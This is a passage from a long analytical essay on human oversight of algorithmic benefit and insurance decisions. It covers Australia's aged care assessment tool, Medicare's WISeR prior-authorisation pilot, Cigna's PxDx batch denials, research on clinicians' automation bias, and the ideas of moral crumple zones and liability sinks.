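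This moves professional judgment from the end of the process to the beginning. An assessor decides whether someone can manage the stairs alone, or needs a memory test, and those choices affect the funding. But she can't adjust the funding for anything the tool doesn't score. Assessors can add free-text notes, which they use when writing the person's support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose an assessor learns that a woman's only carer, her husband, is about to go into hospital. If no scored question captures that, the assessor can plan around it but cannot get the woman any more money.

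It also gives the department an easy reply when a result looks wrong. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of the programme, told the senators that the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it", which is true of any formula. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said the department had "missed the point" by blaming assessors for bad results. An algorithm can produce an inappropriate result from accurate answers, as the Arkansas formula did.

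The department later let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments. An expert called this a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing should help when someone entered a wrong answer. But if the answers were right, an assessor could improve the result only by falsifying them, which is a bad position to put a professional in.

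There is a serious argument for taking away assessors' discretion. Under the old system, Pugh said, people with similar clinical needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved roughly 20 to 25% of home care packages at the highest level in 2024–25, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Some areas may have had frailer applicants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. If every assessor could override the tool freely, much of the variation would probably return.

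An older person who disagrees with her level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to review it. Pugh told the inquiry that the department had registered about 800 requests since November 2025 and finished 181, of which 24 (13%) led to a different decision. As with insurance appeals, the 13% is not an error rate, and most of the cases were still open. Reviewers presumably have to follow the same rules as assessors, which, according to the department's legal advice to assessors, do not allow anyone to approve an ongoing level that differs from the algorithm's. If so, a review can correct wrong answers entered into the algorithm but gives little help to someone whose answers were right.

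### What changed in Australia during 2026

In February 2026 Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae replied that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". This was accurate, but Ryan had asked about the assessors' lack of power over the output.

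The government made some concessions in the following months. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by early July the Senate had passed an opposition bill to restore human oversight, with the governing Labor Party voting against it, and Rae had promised that the government would devise its own solution. The government then announced that it would change the law to allow human intervention where a result is clearly incorrect. Ageing Australia, an industry association, welcomed the plan.

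In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The Ombudsman recommended that delegates be allowed to replace a result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The investigation is strong evidence about the process, but it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or how often they were wrong.

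A parliamentary committee also recommended in November letting clinicians override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The tool cannot be the only cause of delay because, according to ANAO, about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

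Assessors still cannot change a home support level. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare used to pay for most care without prior approval. In January 2026 it began testing prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, in a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Technology companies use AI to help process the requests. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031. In its first year it covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse, including skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulation, epidural injections for back pain and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. It excludes emergency care and inpatient-only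 procedures.

The messenger in WISeR is usually the patient's own doctor. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the procedure:

1. The doctor asks for approval in advance, or skips this step and faces a review of the claim before Medicare pays.
2. The company normally answers within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.
3. Software can help to approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.
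4. After a refusal, the doctor can submit the request again as often as she likes and can ask to discuss the case with a reviewer.
5. If she wants to go ahead without approval, she must first give the patient a written notice that Medicare may not pay.

The patient cannot appeal the refusal itself, because appeals are for denied claims and nobody can file a claim until the patient has had the treatment. A patient who is refused an epidural injection therefore has to find a doctor willing to give it, and risk paying for it, before she can appeal. Nursing home patients face much the same choice when they stay on after coverage ends.

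CMS argues that WISeR protects patients, because an unnecessary procedure can cause pain, bleeding or infection. CMS has not changed what Medicare covers, and each decision still depends on its published coverage criteria. It also hopes to approve as many requests as possible automatically, and plans to exempt doctors who consistently meet the criteria. These aims are reasonable, because Medicare has paid for a good deal of useless treatment and doctors who sell expensive procedures also have a financial interest in them.

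The companies' pay is harder to defend. They receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews, and CMS says they "will only be compensated if they reduce wasteful, inappropriate care". CMS has added some safeguards. A company earns nothing from a refusal that an appeal overturns, is paid only once per patient however often the doctor resubmits, and must cover the cost of handling every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions, cuts payments for poor quality and can remove a company that is often wrong.

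EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records in March 2026, found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5 to 10%. A company that would normally earn $500 from a refusal would still earn at least $450 with a low score. Losing the whole payment on appeal would be a stronger deterrent, but only if patients appeal, and the procedure gives them good reason not to. Companies may therefore fear expulsion from the programme most.

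### What doctors and patients report about WISeR

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for several years to get an epidural for his back. When he arrived in February 2026, he learned that he needed approval first. He had to return about a month later for the injection, and the two trips took ten hours of driving. The clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

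CMS's internal records suggest that such problems were common. In the first three months, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance. The high refusal rate alone does not prove that Virtix was wrong, since CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them. The records are stronger evidence of delay. Companies missed the 72-hour target on many requests, and one went unanswered for 83 days.

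Ohio's records reveal the most about the role of software. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company assigned to the state, warned CMS that its system was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. But in March doctors' offices were complaining of long waits and poor communication. One respondent to a feedback survey had watched three patients cry at the bedside because they had heard nothing about a procedure for spinal fractures. Another described patients in pain calling the office while staff waited weeks for answers.

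Unhappy people are more likely to fill in a feedback form, so the comments cannot be used to estimate how many patients suffered. They do record what the doctor's staff had to tell patients, which was often that there was no decision yet. A request left unanswered for weeks has the same effect on a patient as a refusal until someone answers it, and the rule that a clinician must review every refusal does not prevent these delays.

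### Override, reasons and appeal

The four programmes put their messengers in similar positions, but they differ in what a patient can do about the result.

| Programme | Could the messenger override? | Could the messenger see the reason? | Could the patient appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care, from 2016 | No. The tier fixed the hours. | No. Lawyers uncovered the errors through litigation. | Yes, but without knowing which answers had mattered. |
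| Idaho disability budgets, from 2011 | No. The formula set the budget. | No. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court intervened. | Yes, but without the formula. |
| Australia's Support at Home, from November 2025 | No for the level of ongoing home support. Yes for some short-term and residential care. | Partly. The law sets out some of the criteria, but not all the calculations. | Yes, within 28 days, but the rules tie the level to the algorithm's result. |
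| Medicare's WISeR, from January 2026 | No, but the doctor can resubmit and talk to a reviewer. | Partly. The coverage criteria are public, but little is known about the companies' AI. | Only after treatment, once Medicare has denied the claim. |

WISeR gives staff who deliver denials the most opportunity to contest them, since a doctor can discuss a case directly with the reviewer. It also makes the patient wait longest for a formal appeal. A nurse in Arkansas could not have such a discussion, because no reviewer had exercised judgment about her client.

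### Simple rules and learned models

Only WISeR clearly uses what most people would call AI. Arkansas sorted people with fixed rules, and Idaho's formula fit in a spreadsheet. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* reports that the Australian department objected to a headline that called its tool AI, and described the tool as a "classification algorithm" that applies published rules.

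The department's label is more or less right. The algorithm works in three layers. It identifies what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs, and then "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex. The Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations that make up the third, which are statistical formulas that weigh several factors together. A tool like this is much easier to explain than a large neural network.

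The distinction between a fixed formula and AI would have made no difference to a nurse in Arkansas or an assessor in Idaho, who could not see the rules anyway. It matters more to outsiders who want to check the system, because experts can test a fixed formula line by line once someone releases it. The plaintiffs found the flaws in both American formulas this way, which would be much harder with the AI that WISeR's companies use.

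Papers from Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing show that an official wrote in an internal email in October 2025 that independent experts could scrutinise the classification algorithm because it "is not a black box model". The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes reported that the Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a single person's result.

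## Does a reviewer's signature make the decision a human one?

UnitedHealth's main answer to the charge that nH Predict ended people's coverage is that a doctor signs every denial. Medicare offers much the same assurance about WISeR. How much that assurance means depends on what the signer does before signing. The best-documented case in which signers may have done very little is at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers.

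In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test, calling it "not medically necessary" in a letter signed by one of its medical directors. In March 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news outlet working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the same director had refused roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

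### How Cigna's doctors signed in batches

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It deals with bills for care that the patient has already had:

1. The patient's doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the test or treatment and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software looks up the pair in a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for that procedure.
3. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically.
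4. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to a medical director along with others like it.
5. The director approves the refusals with an electronic signature, and Cigna writes to the patient.

Cigna and its former employees disagree about how carefully the company's medical directors reviewed claims before signing off on denials. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and used no medical judgment. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about 10 seconds. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna told a court that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before agreeing to a denial. That list doesn't include the patient's medical records either. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica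 report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna also said the reviews were individual, but that it sent doctors no more than 50 claims at a time, the same batch size the former doctor described.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review in total, or about two and a half hours per working day for the whole company. One director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have required 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for those two months.

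Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but did not give the court another one. ProPublica does not explain how the company timed its doctors, so the average may well be rough. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 for the directors to have averaged even a minute per claim.

The speed was part of the business case. Former executives said that having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so the refusals were only worth making if reviewers spent little time on them.

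### Cigna's defence

Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting software that speeds up payment. According to the company, it covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that patients who used an in-network doctor should not get a bill, that the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans, and that medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

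The patient has already had the test, so the harm is usually a bill of a few hundred dollars, whereas a nursing home patient may lose the care itself. The 94% also counts in Cigna's favour, but it describes the software's work rather than the doctors', who see only the claims that failed the match.

Cigna also denies that PxDx is an algorithm, both in a press release that described it as software but "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" (Cigna, 2023) and in its formal answer to a lawsuit (Cigna, 2025). A procedure that checks codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, but the label doesn't affect whether a doctor decided anything.

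Cigna could defend the system better by arguing that the denials required no judgment. If a plan pays for vitamin D tests only for certain diagnoses, anyone can check whether a diagnosis code is on the list. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that making doctors review each one would be an "administrative hassle". He may be right about many of the claims. But in those cases Cigna is applying a payment rule, and it is misleading to tell the patient that a doctor found the test medically unnecessary.

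Van Terheyden's appeal is also a reason not to expect too much from individual review. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test, and the company paid.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and the patients argued that Cigna's PxDx system had decided instead. Cigna replied that its directors had made the decisions, citing the patients' own allegation that doctors used the system to deny claims.

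Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reply in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna could not reasonably read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let a claim under California law go ahead, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the software. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's directors had behaved this way.

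The judge dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. According to Cigna's summary, they could not point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to pay. So a patient may have a case that nobody properly made the decision, even if she can't show that it was wrong.

Three of the lawsuit's six original plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, have since lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their bills. A fourth left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Only one of the two remaining plaintiffs still has a claim under California law.

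Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In late August 2026 the two sides asked the court for a new timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The patients would ask for class certification by 29 October, and the arguments over it would run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, Snyder v. Cigna, is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers are questioning Cigna's witnesses for both cases at once.

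### Why careful reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result without checking it enough. It affects reviewers who look at the case, as naviHealth's medical directors are supposed to, but not a doctor who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds, because that doctor has formed no opinion for software to bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, she accepts a wrong result. A related effect is anchoring, in which the first number someone sees shifts her own estimate towards it. A medical director who reads "16.6 days" before opening the file might anchor on it without deciding to trust the software.

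The volume of work makes this worse. If a tool is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who checks every case thoroughly will soon learn that she rarely finds an error. Agreeing is also usually less work. At Cigna it took a click, while disagreeing would presumably have meant finding the records and justifying the payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

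Time pressure can also make reviewers rely more heavily on an AI system. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to abandon a good estimate for a bad one. The time limit made these errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI when rushed, but it did not make the errors more frequent.

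A reviewer also can't catch an error if the information she is given doesn't show it. Two former Cigna doctors complained that claims arrived without basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. An employer's targets can also discourage checking. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases each had cleared. Even if nobody rewarded them for refusing claims, counting cleared cases favours speed, and the quickest way to clear a claim that software has marked for refusal is to refuse it.

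### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers have tested clinicians by deliberately giving them bad automated advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

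An ordinary model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers had also trained models to make systematic errors, such as rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and those lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map over the chest X-ray that showed which areas the model had used. Malcom and Smith point out in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the map could reveal that the model was using something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Yet when clinicians saw explanations from the systematically wrong models, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between them and the clinicians who saw no explanation was small enough to be chance. So giving a reviewer an explanation of the software's result does not ensure that she will notice when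 the result is wrong.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

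Training may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The doctors whose version contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse, according to NEJM Clinician.

A larger trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is more encouraging. It gave 72 doctors, who also had AI training, six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and half of the advice contained serious errors. Some of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a red, amber or green light showing how far to trust its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light combined ratings from three other AI models, so the doctors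 were partly relying on AI to decide when to doubt ChatGPT's advice.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts doing something close to their real jobs.

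None of these experiments involved insurance reviewers, and their results could overstate or understate how well reviewers would do. Participants received wrong advice far more often than a reviewer normally would, which may have made them look worse than they would at work. But they also had the relevant facts and no employer counting their cases. I think a medical director with little information and a monthly scorecard would probably do worse, but nobody has published a test of this.

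### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that weak review can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot carry out the oversight these policies call for. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection to its software by pointing to the person who checks it.

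Green was writing about governments, but his argument closely fits PxDx as ProPublica described it. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna's software could not lawfully have refused van Terheyden's claim alone. The doctor's signature supplied what the law required. A former executive who helped conceive the system said colleagues had worried about a "legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers had approved the system.

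Review can work under the right conditions. The pathologists in Rosbach's study did better with AI than without it, and the traffic lights helped doctors resist bad advice. A reviewer with the full record, enough time and real freedom to disagree should catch some errors that software would miss.

Green can accept all of this. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and that the public should have a say in whether to approve it. The reply sets out the conditions for good review but gives insurers no reason to pay for them, and Cigna, at $135 a refusal, had a reason not to pay. Green's critique is harder to apply to naviHealth because the medical directors' approval rate is still unknown.

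### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for a decision to count as under human control. They were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons.

The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

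One way to test for tracking is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the result changes. Suppose van Terheyden's records had contained a history of broken bones, but his doctor had entered the same diagnosis code. The software would still have refused the claim, and a director who never opened the file would still have signed. PxDx tracks Cigna's coverage policy, since a different code could have produced a payment, but it doesn't track anything about the patient that the codes leave out, and a batch reviewer doesn't correct for that.

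Tracing requires someone who understands the system and its effects, and the director is a poor candidate. She knows in general that she is refusing claims, but not whom she is refusing or what the refusal will do to them. Muney's team and the executives who approved PxDx are much better candidates. They knew how the list worked, and the presentation on the nerve test included predictions of both the number of refusals and "a negative customer experience".

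By this standard, people did decide to refuse van Terheyden's claim. They decided in advance, for everyone with the same pair of codes, and the doctor whose name was on the letter probably took no part in that decision.

### What the law requires of a signer

US law mostly regulates who reviews a denial and what they must consider. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In guidance issued in February 2024, CMS told insurers they may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone.

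California already allowed only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the patients say Cigna broke that rule. The state's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly applies the rule to AI. Texas, Maryland, Nebraska and Arizona passed their own laws in 2025.

| Law | What it requires | Standard for the quality of review |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules, from 2024 | The plan considers the patient's own circumstances, and a professional with suitable expertise reviews a denial before it goes out | Relevant expertise and the facts to consider |
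| California SB 1120, from January 2025 | Only a licensed professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and software may not rely solely on data about groups | The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas SB 815, from September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part | None for the human reviewer, though the state may inspect the system |
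| Maryland HB 820, from October 2025 | Software may not deny care, and must use the patient's individual information | Insurers must review the tool's performance every quarter |
| Nebraska LB 77, from January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | None beyond that |
| Arizona HB 2175, from July 2026 | A medical director individually reviews each denial for lack of medical necessity | Independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |

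Arizona's law comes closest to prohibiting what ProPublica described, because a doctor could hardly exercise independent judgment on 50 claims in 10 seconds. Nebraska's is the easiest to satisfy, because an insurer can argue that the AI was not the sole basis for any denial a doctor has signed.

None of the six sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per reviewer. They also don't require insurers to measure how many wrong denials their reviewers catch, which an insurer could do by adding known errors to the cases they review. A regulator who wants to enforce "independent medical judgment" will therefore need records of how long reviewers spent, what they opened and how often they disagreed with the software.

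### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI have continued since July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered most burdensome. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept those laws.

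An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. Laws on how insurers review claims may be harder to overturn than general AI laws, because Congress has left most insurance regulation to the states since 1945.

Older federal laws already restrict these statutes more than the order does. States generally cannot apply their insurance rules to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and those employers cover most Americans who have insurance through work. Federal law also overrides nearly all state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. SB 1120 therefore does not protect a Medicare Advantage patient in a California nursing home, who has to rely on the federal rule.

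## Do the staff who deliver denials become a moral crumple zone?

The law settles who must sign a denial, but patients, reporters and juries decide for themselves whom to blame for it, and they may pick the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied how this happens after accidents with automated machinery. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology.

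One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, so operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

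Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves. A presidential commission described these wider problems but still wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor.

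Elish uses "moral crumple zone" only for blame that follows from the way a system divides the work, so the term is narrower than scapegoating. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they reacted wrongly. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so on paper only the pilots could have failed.

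An insurer that calls its software a guide and its doctors the decision-makers has a similar arrangement. If a doctor follows a wrong forecast from the software, the mistake is therefore officially the doctor's.

### The liability sink

Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame and left legal liability aside. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies her idea to medicine and the law. Just as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine, clinicians can become "liability sinks" who absorb legal liability for software they don't control and can't fully understand.

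Their example is a program that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own judgment. Under NHS guidance in England, she may still be legally accountable for what she decides.

The doctor is also the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the software company has to find and prove a defect in an opaque product, which is slow and expensive. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and her employer can normally pay.

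Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) argue in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even if her employer pays, and that a company with no liability has less reason to improve its product. They also reject the argument that the doctor deserves the blame because catching bad advice is her job. Hospitals buy AI systems because they can process more information than a doctor can, so when one makes a surprising recommendation, she has no reliable way to tell whether it is wrong or is based on something she missed.

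That last point is weaker for insurance reviewers. A medical director can apply Medicare's criteria to a patient's file without a forecast. She can see that a patient can't get to the bathroom alone, even if she doesn't know how nH Predict arrived at 16.6 days. If she misses this, the cause is more likely to be her workload, her targets or the state of the file than the complexity of the software. She may still be held responsible for a process her employer designed, but in most cases she could have understood the decision she signed.

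### Responsibility gaps and many hands

In a moral crumple zone, blame falls on the wrong person. This differs from a responsibility gap, where something goes wrong and nobody meets the conditions for blame. Many philosophers hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she had control over it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough.

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, applied these conditions to AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor makes the final choice but doesn't control how the system interprets the data and often can't see why it recommends a dose. The engineers can't anticipate every clinical situation. For instance, hospitals can't electronically record some of the fluid that patients lose, so the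 system might recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged. Habli and colleagues concluded that none of the people involved robustly meets the traditional conditions.

In the problem of many hands, by contrast, so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to identify who is responsible. Elish takes the idea from Helen Nissenbaum, who applied it to the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Several programmers and executives had been involved in developing the machine.

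Suppose a patient loses her nursing home coverage too early after naviHealth reviews her case. The designers can say they built a planning tool, and the managers can say doctors make the decisions. The medical director can say she applied Medicare's criteria to the records she was sent. The care coordinator can say he has never denied anyone coverage. All of these statements could be true even though the patient lost care that her plan owed her.

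True responsibility gaps are probably rare in automated denials. An insurer or agency chooses its software, can stop using it, and can check how often it is wrong. Cigna estimated in advance how many nerve tests it would refuse. An organisation that doesn't know its error rate usually hasn't tried to find out, and Habli and colleagues point out that ignorance caused by negligence is no excuse. There could still be a gap if a learned model made a rare kind of mistake that even careful testing would have missed.

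### Messengers, assessors and signers

The operators Elish describes were officially in charge. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. A nurse who hands over a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage has no such authority over the coverage decision. Her duty is to deliver the form properly, so an insurer could hardly defend a bad decision by arguing that she should have decided differently.

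Elish was also writing about accidents, whereas an insurer may intend the denial and so have no malfunction to explain away. She expected crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised event, but patients usually lose their coverage one at a time, with no publicity.

So the staff member who delivers a denial isn't a moral crumple zone in Elish's full sense, but she can still absorb questions and anger that would otherwise reach the insurer. Someone with less time or stamina than Holly Hennessy, who made about 100 phone calls, might have complained only to the nursing home. The Medicare form makes this more likely, because the name and telephone number at the top may be the nursing home's.

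Australia's home care assessors fit the concept much better. They control the assessment answers but not the funding level, yet the official in charge of the programme pointed to those answers when senators asked about inappropriate results. That response implies that the algorithm is sound and any fault lies with the assessor, even if she can see that the result is wrong and cannot correct it. Press coverage of Three Mile Island blamed the plant's operators in much the same way.

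Medical directors who sign denials also fit the idea of a moral crumple zone fairly well. They have the formal power to approve care, and insurers rely on that power when they defend their decisions. A director's name may be on the denial letter, as one was on the letter Nick van Terheyden received. If a denial turned out to be indefensible, the company could call it one doctor's lapse.

But a doctor who signs denials usually has more freedom than a pilot with frozen sensors and a few minutes to act. If she signs 50 in 10 seconds, as one former Cigna doctor described, she must know that she hasn't reviewed them, and she deserves some blame for that. She becomes a crumple zone only if she also takes the blame that belongs to the people who designed the process and counted her cases.

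| Role | Control over the decision | Closest diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | None | An innocent bearer of bad news, who may draw anger away from the insurer |
| Assessor who enters the data | Over the answers, but not the result | Moral crumple zone, if officials blame the answers for a bad result |
| Signer | Full control on paper, often with little time or information | Moral crumple zone or liability sink, but with some real responsibility |
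| Care coordinator | Over extra days and referrals, under pressure from targets | Many hands |
| Tool builder | Over the design, but not over individual cases | Many hands, and occasionally a responsibility gap |
| Decision owner | Over the rule, the tool and any single result | Ordinary responsibility |

### Don't people blame the insurer anyway?

Most people angry about a denial are presumably angry with their insurer. The lawsuits suggest this, since families sued UnitedHealth and Cigna rather than the nurses who brought the forms or the doctors who signed the letters. If the organisation gets the blame, the staff have not shielded it.

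Elish accepts that operators do not always take the blame. In the Therac-25 cases, patients sued the manufacturer, and the New York Times attributed the radiation overdoses to a computer mistake rather than to the technicians. She thinks the timing helped the technicians, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

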